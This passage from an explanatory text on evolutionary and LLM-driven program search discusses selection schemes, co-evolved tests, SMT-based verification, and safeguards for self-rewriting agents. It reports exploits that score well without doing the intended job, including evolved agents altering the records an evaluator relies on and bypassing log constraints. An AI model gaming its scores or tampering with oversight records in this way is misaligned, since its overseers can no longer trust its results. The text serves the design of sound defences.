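A size penalty can favour the right program over its rival, because the right program has five elements and the rival has fifteen. Cheng and colleagues recommend penalising lines of code to discourage programs that hard-code their answers. But exploits that delete something are shorter too. The cache policy that kept every token was five characters shorter than the intended one, so a size penalty would have favoured it.

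A designer can avoid rewarding short, useless programs by considering size only after correctness. In the sorting-network experiments of *Phylogeny-Informed Interaction Estimation Accelerates Co-Evolutionary Learning* (2024), a network gets up to one extra point for being short, which adds pressure to shrink once it can sort all inputs. Katz and Peled use a small length penalty throughout, but accept any program that meets every requirement, whatever its length. One of their runs shows why the penalty should be small. A mutation added a line that slightly lowered the score, but the line became part of a complete solution when a later mutation changed a loop condition. A heavier penalty might have eliminated the program before then.

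Another option is to keep several scores separate instead of adding them up. Under Pareto selection, a program survives unless another is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. The designer then doesn't have to choose weights, which Cheng and colleagues found difficult when weighing a load balancer's speed against its evenness. Pareto selection also stops an exploit from displacing everything else. A schedule that places all 300 transactions and scores 4,400 survives alongside one that places 3 and scores 21,277, because each is better on one measure. But the exploit also survives and continues to produce offspring, so to remove it the designer still has to require that every schedule include all the transactions.

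Lexicase selection considers the tests one at a time. According to *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021), the software chooses each parent by shuffling the tests and keeping only the programs that do best on the first one. From these, it keeps the best on the second test, and so on until one program remains or the tests run out. It settles any remaining tie at random, then reshuffles the tests for the next parent. Here is an example with three tests:

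| Program | Error on test 1 | Error on test 2 | Error on test 3 | Total error | Chance of becoming the parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 4 | 9 | 1 in 6 |
| B | 0 | 7 | 0 | 7 | 1 in 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| D | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 | 1 in 3 |

If test 1 comes first, A and B remain, and A wins if test 2 is next, while B wins if test 3 is next. If test 2 comes first, D wins immediately, and if test 3 comes first, B does. Lexicase selection never chooses program C, even though C has the lowest total error and would win any tournament it entered. It often chooses D, which is the worst overall but may contain the only code that handles test 2 correctly.

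*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection has outperformed tournament selection on two standard sets of program-synthesis problems and seems to maintain more variety in the population. This makes it a better way to search for programs that pass the tests, but it doesn't correct tests that are wrong or incomplete. If D's zero on test 2 came from an exploit, D would still have a one in three chance of becoming a parent.

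The same is true of methods that keep the population diverse. Poudel and colleagues ran four searches with 9 or 12 islands, compared with 3 in their original run, and varied how randomly the language model chose its edits. Two of the four still ended with the policy that discarded nothing. Diversity helps a search move away from a poor design, but it can also lead the search to an exploit that scores higher.

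### Tests that evolve with the programs

A designer who can't think of enough good tests can evolve them too. Hillis (1990), in *Co-Evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure*, did this with sorting networks for sixteen numbers. The networks soon sorted most ordinary test lists correctly, so the tests no longer separated better networks from worse ones. Hillis therefore evolved a second population made up of test lists, which scored well when networks failed to sort them, so the lists became harder as the networks improved.

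Casas (2015), in *A review of landmark articles in the field of co-evolutionary computing*, says Hillis got notable results only after he added these competing tests, but criticises him for presenting few measurements. Sorting networks, unlike most programs, can be tested completely, because a network that correctly sorts all 65,536 sequences of sixteen zeros and ones will sort any sixteen numbers. Evolved lists can save time during the search, and the complete test can then check the winning network.

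When tests evolve alongside programs, as in co-evolution, what the programs are selected for can also drift. Suppose there are three kinds of input and each program can handle only two. If the programs fail on the third kind, tests of that kind spread. Programs that handle it then take over, but they can no longer handle the first kind, so tests of the first kind spread next. Each generation beats the previous generation's tests, but no program ever handles all three kinds. This is called cycling, and *Using coevolution and substitution of the fittest* (2022) notes that it is more likely when the contest resembles rock-paper-scissors, where no option beats all the others.

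A common remedy is the hall of fame, which Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew introduced in 1996. The search saves the best test from each generation and uses these old tests alongside the current ones. In the example, the saved tests soon include all three kinds of input, and a program must handle all three to get a perfect score. However, the old tests can eventually outnumber the current ones. After 100 generations, a search with 20 current tests has 100 saved ones, which make up 83% of the total. Stefano Nolfi and Dario Floreano, who evolved robots to chase or escape from one another, warned that programs may then adapt more to former opponents than to current ones.

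The opposite failure is disengagement, in which one side becomes so strong that the other can't learn from the contest. If every test defeats every program, all the programs score zero and chance determines which ones reproduce, just as it does when every program has a perfect score. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes making the tests less harsh, and its results with sorting networks suggest this can help. A designer might, for example, give more credit to a test that defeats three quarters of the programs than to one that defeats them all. *Substitution of the Fittest* (2021) proposes another remedy and tests it in a deliberately simple number game.

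Rosin and Belew also divided the points for passing a test among the programs that passed it. If a test is worth 1 point and ten programs pass it, each gets 0.1, but if only one passes, it gets the whole point. This protects a program with a rare ability, much as lexicase selection does.

Evolving the inputs doesn't correct the rule that decides whether an output is right, so it would not have exposed GenProg's empty list.

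### Searching with a formal verifier

A formal verifier can check a program on every input at once. Katz and Peled use an SMT solver, software that determines whether any values satisfy a logical formula. The solver receives a formula φ that describes the permitted inputs, a formula η that describes what the program computes, and a requirement ψ on the result. It then looks for values that satisfy

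φ ∧ η ∧ ¬ψ

which means a permitted input for which the program breaks the requirement. If no such values exist, the program is correct for every permitted input. If the solver finds some, they are a counterexample, and the search adds them to the tests for later programs. The score combines the results of these tests with the solver's verdict, which also distinguishes programs that are right for some inputs from programs that are never right. Krawiec, Błądek and Swan later presented a similar approach as counterexample-driven genetic programming.

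In one run, Katz and Peled searched for a program that averages two whole numbers, rounding down, without ever producing an intermediate result too large to store. The search passed through three programs, shown here with two examples on 8-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 255. The operation `>> 1` halves a number and drops any remainder.

| Program | Result for 200 and 100 | Result for 3 and 5 |
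|---|---|---|
| `(X + Y) >> 1` | 22 | 4 |
| `(X >> 1) + (Y >> 1)` | 150 | 3 |
| `(X and Y) + ((X xor Y) >> 1)` | 150 | 4 |

The first program fails on large numbers because 200 + 100 is 300, which rolls over to 44, and the solver found a counterexample of this kind. The second program avoids the overflow but loses a remainder twice when both numbers are odd, and the solver found a counterexample to it too. The solver proved the third correct. In binary, `X and Y` keeps the digits that are 1 in both numbers, and `X xor Y` keeps those that are 1 in only one. The sum of X and Y equals twice `X and Y` plus `X xor Y`, and the program computes half of that without forming the full sum.

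The proof covers only the written requirement. Suppose the designer had required only that the result lie between X and Y, inclusive. The program that returns X meets this requirement for every input, so the solver finds no counterexample and proves the program correct. A verifier rules out programs that pass the tests while violating the specification, but it does not rule out programs that meet the specification without doing what the designer wants.

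Katz and Peled faced such a gap in another problem, in which two processes share a resource and must never use it at the same time. A program that never lets either process use the resource meets this requirement, so they also required that a waiting process eventually get its turn. Programs earned no credit for the second requirement until they met the first. The verifier was a model checker, which examines every possible execution of a program with a limited number of states. The search rediscovered a solution similar to Dekker's classic algorithm and found two that Katz and Peled consider arguably simpler than Peterson's well-known algorithm.

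Proofs are often unavailable for larger problems. Katz and Peled's average program has no loops, which makes it easy to translate into a formula. No algorithm can verify every program that has to work for any number of processes, so for these programs they instead check many configurations and keep the ones that cause failures. They used this method on α-core, a published protocol for coordinating processes, and evolved configurations until one exposed an error. The search then corrected a faulty line. The new version passed the collected checks, which is good evidence but not a proof.

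Controllers for physical systems add another complication because their equations involve real numbers. *Formal controller synthesis for hybrid systems using genetic programming* (2020) uses a solver that can prove that no violation exists. When it can't prove this, it may report only that a slightly altered version of the formula has a violation, so some of its counterexamples are near misses rather than real failures. Even a complete proof would apply only to the designer's equations, not to the real machine.

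### Constraints on programs that rewrite themselves

Programs that edit their own code need these protections and a few more, because an edit can affect every later generation. Isolation means running each agent in a sandbox with its own copy of the files and no access to the network or other agents. An agent that deletes the answer files then damages only its own copy. Using a fresh sandbox for each agent also prevents one agent from leaving altered files for the next. But the new agent's code has to leave the sandbox to enter the archive, so later agents can still inherit an exploit.

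A time limit stops endless loops and controls costs. Software outside the sandbox should measure elapsed time, not processor time. The limit should also cover any programs the agent starts. Otherwise, the agent could hand its work to a second program and finish on time.

With a fixed evaluator, agents can't edit the tests, the scoring code or the rules for choosing parents. They also must not control the records that the evaluator uses, as the missing markers in the Darwin Gödel Machine showed. The software that runs the tools could log each use itself, so that editing the agent's code wouldn't change the log.

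Human approval can catch changes that automatic checks weren't designed to detect, but it takes time. If a person spends five minutes on each of 8,000 candidates, the work takes 667 hours, or nearly 17 working weeks. If only 1% of candidates change permissions, logging or the code that produces successors, reviewing just those would take less than seven hours, but would miss harmful changes elsewhere. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, list several ways for people to guide a search, including choosing parents, changing the incentives during a run and stopping a harmful agent. They acknowledge that this can be too expensive, and suggest investigating whether models trained to predict human preferences could do some of the work. Such a model would also score candidates imperfectly, and the search could exploit its errors.

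*Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that constraints suited to an early stage of an open-ended search, which keeps producing new kinds of behaviour without a fixed goal, may stop working as the agents change. For example, a ban on editing one log file is useless once an agent has built a tool that bypasses the file. But revising the constraints changes what the search selects for, and a mistake in a revision can cause goal drift.

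### What constraints can cost

Ecoffet and colleagues argue that control over a search is in tension with its creativity. They compare two societies that want to develop a particular technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and share everything. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and may share. The second society would probably make much less progress, but the first might also discover and publish new ways to make weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best balance between control and creativity.

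The argument for loose constraints is strongest when nobody can write down the goal. Natural selection rewarded only survival and reproduction, yet it produced human intelligence. A designer who hopes for a similar discovery can't reject every program that lacks an obvious use. Ecoffet and colleagues add that it may even be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that produced them, since much of what people value, such as love and justice, goes beyond maximising reproduction. Relying on this is risky, because such an agent could just as well adopt aims that nobody values.

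Many constraints on a search for a particular piece of software exclude only useless programs, such as schedulers that omit transactions. Other constraints also exclude good programs. Jin and colleagues accept that fixing the loss function rules out innovations in how the loss is calculated. Cheng and colleagues found that hints about grouping transactions led the search to worse schedulers, and that without them it found a rule that was 30% faster. But when a search for a load balancer stalled, a hint about proportional allocation raised the score by 28%. They therefore suggest starting without hints and adding them when progress stops.

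A tighter constraint can also help the search. In Poudel and colleagues' first long search for a cache policy, the best result after 500 iterations scored 73.4. They then restricted the editable section to the scoring formula and listed the available measurements as its inputs. A run of the same length reached 90.1 and used a measurement that the earlier searches had not used. This was a single run with two changes, so the gain may have come from the list of inputs rather than the restriction.

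Ecoffet and colleagues suggest measuring the trade-off directly. In one proposed benchmark, a search based on MAP-Elites would receive lists of desirable and undesirable kinds of solution. It would have to find good examples of every desirable kind without ever producing a high-scoring example of an undesirable one. In a simpler version, the search would have to find as many new behaviours as possible for a simulated robot without the robot ever hitting a wall during the search.
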